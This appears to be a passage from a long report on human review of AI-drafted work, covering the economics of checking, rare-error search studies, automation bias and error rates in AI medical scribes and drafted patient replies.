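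Bartolucci and Vivo ask even more of the reviewer, who must spot the risky drafts at a glance. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could check an AI's answers by clicking links or searching the web. Without any indication of how certain the AI was, how much they checked did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers. With an uncertainty estimate for the answer, 51% said they had searched the web when the answer was wrong, and 40% when it was right. This is an improvement, but about half of the wrong answers still went without a search.

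### Several errors, or harder ones

The formula assumes one error per draft, but it also applies to drafts with several errors if the reviewer looks for all of them at once. The expected losses from the errors then add up, so the average number of errors per draft replaces q. The formula becomes less accurate if errors cluster, because finding one is then a reason to keep looking.

Lijo also tried a version in which the reviewer stops at the first error. In that version, the escape rate rises slightly as drafts get better, from 0.60% when q is 30% to 0.84% when q is 2%.

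A change in the kind of error can do more damage. In the formula, κ stays at five minutes however good the drafts become, but a better model may make only subtle mistakes. Suppose q falls from 20% to 2% while κ, the average time to find an error, rises from five minutes to 15. The threshold becomes 15 ÷ 590, or 2.5%, so checking is no longer worth the time and all the errors escape. The escape rate more than doubles, from 0.85% to 2%, even though the reviewer knows the error rate and makes the best decision.

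The average total per draft still falls, from 22.8 minutes to 12. The new tool is better by Lijo's accounting, but a client who cares only about accuracy would disagree. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) finds a similar conflict in a more general model of decisions where gathering information takes effort. AI advice changes how much information people gather themselves, and their final decisions can get worse even though they balance accuracy against effort as well as possible.

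### When someone else pays for the mistake

Lijo's reviewer counts every minute lost to an error, no matter who loses it. Few employees are in that position. If a reviewer bears only a tenth of the loss, an escaped error takes 60 minutes from them instead of 600, and their personal threshold for checking rises to 10% (5 ÷ 50). With a draft error rate of 20%, they check for three and a half minutes and let errors through in 10% of drafts. At 2%, they don't check. They already know the error rate, so publishing it wouldn't change how much they check.

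A time target can have a similar effect. If it leads reviewers to weigh each minute of checking twice as heavily, q† doubles, and so does the escape rate wherever they still check.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict with a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the model, access to AI cannot make the employer worse off if the worker and the employer value success, failure and effort in the same way. But if the employer has more to lose from a failure than the worker does, access to AI can make the employer worse off, because some workers rationally delegate too much and check too little.

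A small difference in the ability to check can completely change the best way to work. One worker may do best by delegating to the AI, while a colleague who is slightly worse at checking may do best by working by hand. A more capable AI can leave the employer worse off if it tempts people who are poor at checking to stop doing the work themselves.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a clinician reading medical images. The clinician got every finding right in 45% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39% with AI, while spending about a third less time. From these figures they calculate that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference in accuracy is two cases, and the calculation assumes that the model is correct, so the example shows how to apply the model but doesn't confirm it.

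When a team is busy, time spent checking one draft delays every other draft in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo find that reviewers should then raise their risk threshold for checking. In one of their examples, riskier drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of error now passes unread. This is the best policy for a team that can't hire or turn away work, but it means people check least when drafts are most likely to contain errors.

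Escaped errors can also lengthen the queue when they come back for repair. In another of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand, while an AI draft takes half an hour to review and has a 15% chance of returning for repairs that average about 2.3 hours. The tool reduces the average human time per task by 15%, but tasks wait longer than they would without it unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time. The wait grows because an occasional long repair holds up every task behind it, and the average time saved doesn't include that delay.

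### Attention that never flags

The formula also assumes that the reviewer searches equally well throughout the day, so someone who has just read 300 clean drafts is as likely to spot the next error as someone who found one a minute ago. But attention lapses, and using pay to prevent that may be expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI improves. Some users in *Looks Fine to Me* decided to check less, as Lijo's reviewer would, but others didn't notice at the time that they were checking less.

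## Why people miss rare errors, and what it costs to keep them looking

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes vigilance experiments in which people watched for brief signals and were more likely to miss them when they were rare. AHRQ sees a similar risk of automation complacency in medicine, because if AI models rarely make errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and fail to catch the few that occur. Qi and Wang cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that even trained experts in aviation, medicine and process control relied too much on automated systems, and that standard interventions did not eliminate the problem.

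A reviewer also needs a reason to keep looking. An employer can offer a bonus for correct work, but the bonus has less effect as drafts improve, even on someone whose attention never lapses.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

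If the images were drafts and the targets were errors, the share of drafts with an error (q) would have fallen from 50% to 1%, and the share of errors caught (s) from 93% to 70%. The escape rate, the share of drafts with an uncaught error, would still have fallen from 3.5% to 0.3%. But if people had kept catching 93% of the errors, it would have fallen to 0.07%, less than a quarter of that.

Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to end their searches sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were accidental key presses. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among up to 18 everyday objects, and let half the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

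| Images containing a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before correcting their answers, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the first group. They had often noticed the tool but answered too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists would make the same mistake, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while participants took less than three seconds per image.

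But radiologists do seem to miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, for a different reason. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that in many rare-target misses, the observer never looked at the target. Giving observers a chance to correct their answers does not help with those misses.

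*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also appears among airport screeners and drivers, but it does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

One kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches misspelt drug names could therefore still miss a note that describes the wrong patient.

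Simple remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including putting two people on the same search and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

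### When the suggestion is wrong

A machine's suggestion can mislead people even when errors are common. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions, which served as training, were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

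| Radiologists' experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two in the experiment's proportions, 28 right suggestions to 12 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected only about a fifth of the wrong ones. They had trouble telling which suggestions to reject.

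No real AI made the suggestions, and the researchers chose which ones would be wrong. The 30% error rate is far higher than reviewers of good drafts would face, so the experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway people but not what happens once errors become rare. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone.

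AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in a later eye-tracking study, readers typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. In those cases they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which may help explain the bias.

Yet real AI has improved breast screening overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

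The trial doesn't show how many of the AI's own mistakes the radiologists caught. They may well have been worse at finding the cancers the AI missed, as in the eye-tracking study, while finding more cancers in total. Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit in such detection tasks stronger than the evidence of harm, which comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

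If people check less when they trust the machine more, a better AI could in theory lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. They had to pick the candidates with the best mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua measured using scores from an OECD skills survey.

Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and they knew its accuracy. The recruiters practised on 12 applications, learning after each one whether they were right, and then judged 32 without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

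Recruiters with the 75% AI followed its advice less often than those with the 85% AI. They also spent longer on each application and opened more of its sections. The effect on their decisions was much smaller. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. A second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, favoured the weaker AI, but Collins notes that this result was only just statistically significant.

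Collins also observes that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time without a recruiter. For this task, the employer's best choice was to remove the reviewer rather than try to keep them attentive.

Dell'Acqua's theory gives a different answer because it assumes that a person who makes the effort always decides correctly. Under that assumption, decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because the person does all the work, and also if the AI is perfect. Mistakes happen only when the AI is good enough for people to rely on but still fallible. The assumption doesn't fit the experiment, in which recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

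Recruiters also read that the better AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and had made "some". This wording, rather than the accuracy figures, may have changed how hard they worked. Collins doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate but was more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. No replication appears to have settled whether these differences hold.

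### From images to fluent drafts

Unlike the brief signals in vigilance experiments, a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it. Reviewers can reread what they doubt, so the hasty keypresses that Fleck and Mitroff identified should cause fewer misses. The habit of stopping early seems more likely to carry over to document review. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 long reports could easily start to skip the appendix.

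An error in fluent text is harder to recognise than a tool among toys in a laboratory search task. If a clinical note says "left knee" instead of "right knee", it reads just as smoothly, so a reviewer has to remember the visit or compare the note with a recording to catch the mistake. Laboratory miss rates could therefore underestimate how often reviewers miss errors when they only read the draft, and overestimate it when they compare every line with the source.

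The error rate per statement can also be much lower than q. Suppose one clinical note in ten contains a wrong statement and each note has 40 statements. A doctor who reads every line is then looking for one wrong statement in 400, which is closer to the rate of rare targets in the laboratory than to the rate of common ones.

The radiologists and recruiters also judged each case themselves, with an AI suggestion beside it, so they could form a view before looking at the suggestion. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is a safer way to use AI. A person who receives a complete draft usually starts from the machine's version. That might make a draft even more persuasive than a suggestion, but these experiments didn't test it.

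### Why a bonus for correct work stops working

Suppose an employer can't see how hard a reviewer looks, and so pays a bonus B for every draft that is correct after review. The result is correct unless the draft contained an error that the reviewer missed, so the expected bonus is

**B × [1 − q × (1 − s(e))]**

Here e is the reviewer's effort and s(e) is the detection rate that it achieves. The return to a little more effort is

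**B × q × s′(e)**

where s′(e) is how much detection improves with that extra effort. The reviewer stops once the return no longer covers the trouble of looking further. If q falls and the employer wants the same effort as before, B has to rise in proportion to 1/q. When q falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus must rise tenfold.

Checking can affect the bonus on one draft in ten when the error rate is 10%, but on only one in a hundred when it is 1%. The other 99 drafts earn the bonus whether or not anyone reads them.

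On Lijo's search curve, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, eight minutes of checking finds about 80% of errors. A reviewer who wants a dollar for each extra minute of effort would need a bonus of about $250 per correct draft to make the eighth minute worthwhile if 10% of drafts contain an error, and about $2,500 if 1% do. These figures ignore the time for repairs. The employer would pay the bonus on nearly every draft.

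Fining the reviewer $2,500 for every escaped error would create the same incentive and would seem much cheaper. With eight minutes of checking, the reviewer would lose an average of about $5 per draft. With q at 10% and a fine of $250, the average loss would also be $5. But an employee usually can't pay $2,500 for one mistake, and the employer would have to prove who made it.

The tenfold rise also applies only if the employer still wants eight minutes of checking, and a lower q would normally justify less. In Lijo's main example, an escaped error loses 600 minutes, or $600 at the same dollar a minute. A bonus of $600 per correct draft would lead the reviewer to choose the best checking time at any error rate, so it wouldn't need to grow as q fell. But it would still be far too expensive, because with q at 2%, the best amount of checking saves an average of only about $2.50 per draft compared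 with no checking.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation might delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even if a reliable AI with an attentive reviewer would give the best results. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had reached a related conclusion in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, finding that an employer who needs a person's effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

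Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests the less perverse option of using an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If reviewers know where it tends to fail, they can concentrate on the drafts with a high q, where the same bonus motivates more effort.

### Can a cleverer bonus avoid the problem?

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that no payment scheme solves the problem if pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct. This holds even if an employer pays only for long runs of correct work, checks a random sample, or compares reviewers with one another. With a fixed payment per correct result, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/q. More complicated schemes might slow the growth, but for reviewers who are indifferent to risk, the payment must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/q. That minimum doubles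 when q falls from 10% to 1%, and grows without limit as q approaches zero.

When few drafts contain errors, a reviewer who checks nothing can look careful. Suppose two reviewers each handle 100 drafts, one reading none of them and the other catching 80% of errors. If 10% of drafts contain an error (q = 10%), the first has almost no chance of a perfect record of missing no errors, and the second has about a 13% chance. At q = 1%, their chances rise to 37% and 82%, so a prize for a perfect record would often go to someone who did no checking.

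The proof assumes that the employer can't observe effort, that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that they know q and their own chance of catching an error. It also covers only drafts with the AI's natural errors, because if the employer plants errors, the return to checking depends on how many it adds.

An employer can also reward people for doing the work themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Accepting is rational whenever the person's advantage in accuracy, multiplied by the extra pay for a correct answer, is worth less to them than avoiding the effort. Suppose a correct answer pays six pence and the person is five percentage points more accurate than the AI. Working alone then earns an average of only 0.3 pence more per answer. If avoiding the effort is worth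 more than that to them, they will accept the AI's answer even though they know their own is more likely to be right.

Researchers tested three ways of paying 180 people to classify distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. Another earned three pence, plus three more if they chose to solve the problem themselves. The last group also earned three pence, plus six more if they solved it themselves when the AI wasn't confident. The maximum pay was the same for everyone.

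The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results. The bonus available on every photograph encouraged people to chase the extra money even when it made them less accurate. The AI's errors weren't rare in this study, however, since the researchers had chosen a third of the photographs because people did better on them than the AI. A bonus aimed at low-confidence answers also can't help with errors that the AI makes confidently.

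### When workers misjudge a better AI

The pay models assume that reviewers know the error rate, q. But a reviewer's incentive depends on the q they expect, so one who thinks q is a tenth of its true value needs ten times the bonus to be equally motivated.

Qi and Wang call the resulting decline in performance the scaling paradox. In the earlier example, a worker completed 0.32 successful projects an hour alone but only 0.13, the low point, with an AI that they greatly overrated. If the worker overestimates the AI's rate of improvement by the same factor throughout, they stop reviewing when it actually succeeds 13% of the time. After that they have no more effort to withdraw, so each improvement in the AI raises output. Output returns to 0.32 once the AI succeeds 32% of the time by itself, and further progress raises it above what the worker achieved alone.

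Qi and Wang prove that such a decline occurs when the overestimate exceeds a threshold that depends on how long a project takes to set up. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit as it improves, but more slowly, because they spend too long on each project.

The decline is worse for the employer than for the worker. A worker who overrates the AI rushes through more projects, and the employer pays for the AI on every project, including those that fail. Qi and Wang consider charging workers for some of the AI's cost, which would encourage them to spend longer on each project. Correcting workers' beliefs about the AI addresses over-trust more directly.

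### Duty, liability and paying for effort

Many professionals check their work because they think they should, but whether this solves the incentive problem depends on what they care about. A doctor who dreads harming a patient has more at stake than a bonus, yet the chance that checking will prevent harm still falls as q falls. If the doctor also takes pride in reading every note properly, that gives them a reason to check that doesn't depend on finding errors.

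Some evidence suggests that motivation can help. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that more motivated people showed a smaller rare-target effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people got better at finding rare targets when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, but how often a target appeared influenced them more than its reward. The recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20, but they still put less effort into applications when they had the better AI.

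Liability raises the stakes more than most bonuses could. If a missed error might lead to a $500,000 lawsuit, even a small chance of preventing one can justify several minutes of checking. Users who feel accountable for their decisions may also show less automation bias, Dratsch said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the organisations that operate AI liable for its errors can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI.

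Many reviewers will never face such a claim. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, argues that a promise to pay for mistakes may work in a German software contract but be void in a British one and not worth enforcing in an American one. In German child protection, the state takes on the liability. Even reviewers who could be penalized have to believe there may be an error to find. Qi and Wang cite *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a US lawyer gave a court AI-generated citations with fabricated quotations. The lawyer had a professional duty to check them and was sanctioned.

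Bauer also points out that paying reviewers for individual drafts leaves out the practice they need to stay able to catch errors. In Bauer's model, skill fades over time and people rebuild it only by working through cases in which the AI fails, so as failures become rarer, people must work through a larger share of cases in full to keep the same skill. With illustrative figures for radiology and an AI failure rate of 10%, Bauer puts that share at 92%. The figure would be lower if people also learned from cases the AI got right, or from training.

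The surest way around the bonus problem is to pay for checking itself. An employer who can see that someone compared every figure with its source can pay for that work however rare errors are, without waiting for mistakes to find out who was careless. This works less well if the employer can see only the time spent. In the search experiments, people still missed rare targets when researchers made them slow down, and Fleck and Mitroff suggest that some may have just waited before starting to look.

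## Clinicians checking notes and messages drafted by AI

Research on AI scribes includes large studies of time and editing and smaller ones of errors in drafts, but very little on the errors that remain after a clinician signs the note.

### From recording to signature

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides AI note-taking into five steps. A microphone picks up the conversation, speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft, and the finished note goes into the patient's record.

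Errors can arise during speech recognition, before the language model writes anything. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, one speech-recognition system changed the instructed time for wearing a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The language model can then leave out something the patient said or add something nobody said.

Hospitals rely on the clinician's review to catch these errors. According to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*, the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians and found that the scribes' notes were consistently worse. The researchers recommended using scribes only for drafts that a clinician reviews and edits. O'Kane and colleagues note that under NHS guidance in England, using scribes safely requires a risk assessment first.

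Some software makes part of the review easy. Abridge, a scribe used in more than 150 US health systems, lets clinicians highlight any passage in the draft to see the matching part of the transcript, according to *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026). A doctor unsure whether the patient said "left knee" can check in seconds.

But omissions can't be highlighted. If the patient mentioned an allergy and the draft leaves it out, the doctor has to remember the conversation or read the whole transcript, which could use up much of the time the scribe saved. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) describes the difference between noticing false additions and noticing omissions as one between recognition and recall. Clinicians only have to recognise that a false addition in front of them is wrong, but to notice an omission they have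 to recall what the patient said, which is harder if they have seen several other patients since.

Omissions were also the most common errors in Biro's test of two commercial scribes. Researchers and medical residents read aloud scripts based on 11 real visits, and the scribes produced 44 drafts. Reviewers found 127 errors across 31 of the drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

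Automated checks could make omissions an even larger share of the errors that clinicians face. Abridge runs its drafts through software that looks for claims the transcript doesn't support, then corrects or removes them. This can eliminate false additions but does nothing about omissions.

Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 additions and 50 omissions, and clinicians catch 80% of the additions but only 30% of the omissions. They catch 55 of the 100 errors and miss 45. If software first removes 45 of the additions, the same clinicians, checking just as carefully, catch 19 of the remaining 55 errors. Their detection rate (s) falls from 55% to 35%, although the number of errors they miss also falls, from 45 to 36.

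### How many drafts contain an error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were recordings and others were scenarios the researchers wrote, and the study involved no real patients. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and discarded the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that remained affected 31.3% of the notes.

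Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultations were by telephone. In one note, the scribe recorded a patient's inaudible name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

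The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and might have prevented some of the invented dates. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%.

The standard for what counts as an error makes a much bigger difference. For a sample of the notes, the researchers replaced the AI reviewer's strict instructions with lenient ones that made it easier to confirm an error. The share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital that looks up a scribe's draft error rate (q) therefore also needs to know how it was measured.

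*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians assessed 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations, meaning invented information, in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

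| Study | Who looked for errors | Drafts with a reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Biro | Residents reviewing simulated visits | 70% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models with strict instructions | 31% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians reviewing their own visits | 32% (5% serious) |

The similar figures in the last two rows are partly a coincidence, because the studies used different scribes and different definitions. The physicians at Davis could report only the errors they noticed. A physician who had forgotten a patient's remark about weight loss wouldn't have noticed that the draft left it out.

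Clinicians' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI scribe's notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI notes contained more invented information than clinicians' notes but left out less. An AI scribe could therefore omit many details and still produce a more complete record than a doctor typing from memory.

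### What the studies of time saved measured

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, the Nabla scribe, or no scribe for two months. Physicians with Nabla reduced their time in notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. Those with DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about three out of ten visits, so these averages include many notes written without one.

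In a survey, physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. They could report only the inaccuracies they had noticed, and Fox and colleagues point out that the researchers didn't audit the notes.

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published a larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, across five US academic medical centres. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, or about 10% less. Clinicians also saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. At four of the centres, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't.

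Total time in the electronic record fell by slightly less, 13.4 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as answering messages or reviewing documentation for accuracy. But the researchers didn't measure how clinicians used that time, or how many errors were in the notes they signed.

Neither study gives a count of errors, so neither can be used to calculate Lijo's break-even cost. Suppose a clinician sees 16 patients in eight hours, so saving 16 minutes means saving one minute per note. If using the scribe results in one extra error per hundred notes, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 100 minutes to deal with. With five extra errors per hundred notes, the limit is 20 minutes each.

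An error in a medical record can take a long time to correct because it spreads. Klang (2026) points out that people and software can copy, summarise and code a signed note, and that other AI tools may read it later. Abridge drafts new notes using those from previous visits, so a mistake that a doctor misses in one note could reappear in a later one.

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, came closer to measuring the time spent on checking. They studied 14 US emergency departments where clinicians could choose whether to use Abridge for each note. They compared the same clinicians' notes with and without it and found no significant difference in editing time. With AI, editing took a median of 0.17 minutes longer, with a range from one minute shorter to about a minute and a half longer.

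For notes without AI, this measure left out the time spent writing or dictating the first version. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with AI, so the tool apparently saved them some writing but no revising. These results don't show whether they checked the AI's drafts as carefully as their own, because a draft that someone else wrote should need more checking and the timer could miss much of it. The timer started only when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft, and it excluded periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. If a doctor read the whole draft carefully and then changed one word, it might have recorded only a few seconds of editing.

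### What clinicians change in a draft

At Davis, the scribe's vendor also measured how much of each draft physicians changed. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Because of technical problems, the vendor had these figures for only 12.7% of the pilot's 7,545 notes, and for none from dermatology, obstetrics and gynaecology, or endocrinology.

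Some of the variation reflects the doctor's specialty. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. But *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that editing varied more between individual clinicians than between specialties, and that a small group made very few changes. Those clinicians might be careless or just less particular about wording.

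Taylor and colleagues don't report how many of the 143 unedited notes at Davis contained errors. If those notes were no better than the average draft, about eight entered the record with a potentially serious error. The true number was probably lower, because physicians had more reason to leave a good draft unedited.

Physicians edited about 85% of the drafts for which the vendor had data, but reported a problem in only 32% of those they assessed. Although the two samples differ, this suggests they made many changes to drafts they thought were correct.

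Many of the edits clinicians make to AI drafts concern medical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 713 edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests and other orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medication. In one case, a clinician corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. But other edits to medical content only added detail, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". The study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so its results don't show how often clinicians approved a faulty draft unchanged.

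Clinicians edit AI-drafted notes for several reasons. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Some corrected serious mistakes, such as a spouse's history of organ transplant recorded as the patient's. Others added detail to satisfy insurers, shortened long passages, or changed "it's not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" in case the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

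In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 draft note sections with their final versions and found the same caution. Where clinicians replaced text, they added cautious wording to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all such wording from 3,135. When they changed "likely" to "possibly", they may have been correcting the AI's overconfidence or protecting themselves against a lawsuit.

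Clinicians fill some of the gaps in drafts. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added a median of 50 words per note across 248 notes and deleted a median of zero. Some additions may have been details the scribe missed, and others may have been test results that nobody mentioned aloud. Finding out what else was missing would require comparing the notes with the recordings.

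Even extensive editing doesn't always improve a draft. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which an AI system questioned patients and drafted notes for a supervising physician. The physicians often edited the notes, usually to shorten them. But independent evaluators who compared edited and unedited notes found no significant improvement in the quality of the diagnoses or treatment plans.

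### Twenty physicians and four faulty messages

AI also drafts replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. Another study led by Biro, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, directly tested whether physicians notice errors in these drafts. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

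In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed 18 AI drafts, four of which (22%) contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, so roughly 15% of all the replies went out with an error.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed the error in each one, at least 20% of the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated every edit as evidence of careful checking would have wrongly concluded that these physicians had checked the draft carefully.

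After the test, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers suggested that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct. That fits the laboratory findings on rare errors, but the experiment couldn't confirm it because it didn't compare physicians who saw many faulty drafts with others who saw few. It also didn't show how many of these problems physicians would have missed if they had written the replies themselves.

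Human review has been more effective with notes produced by speech recognition, an older technology. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so those errors may have been easier to spot than a false statement in a language model's fluent prose.

In everyday practice, clinicians don't use most of the replies that AI drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare workers at a large New York health system. They used 19.4% of the drafts, although use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to review.

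In real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always needed to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such replies. The effects on time were inconsistent. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts could even add to the editing work.

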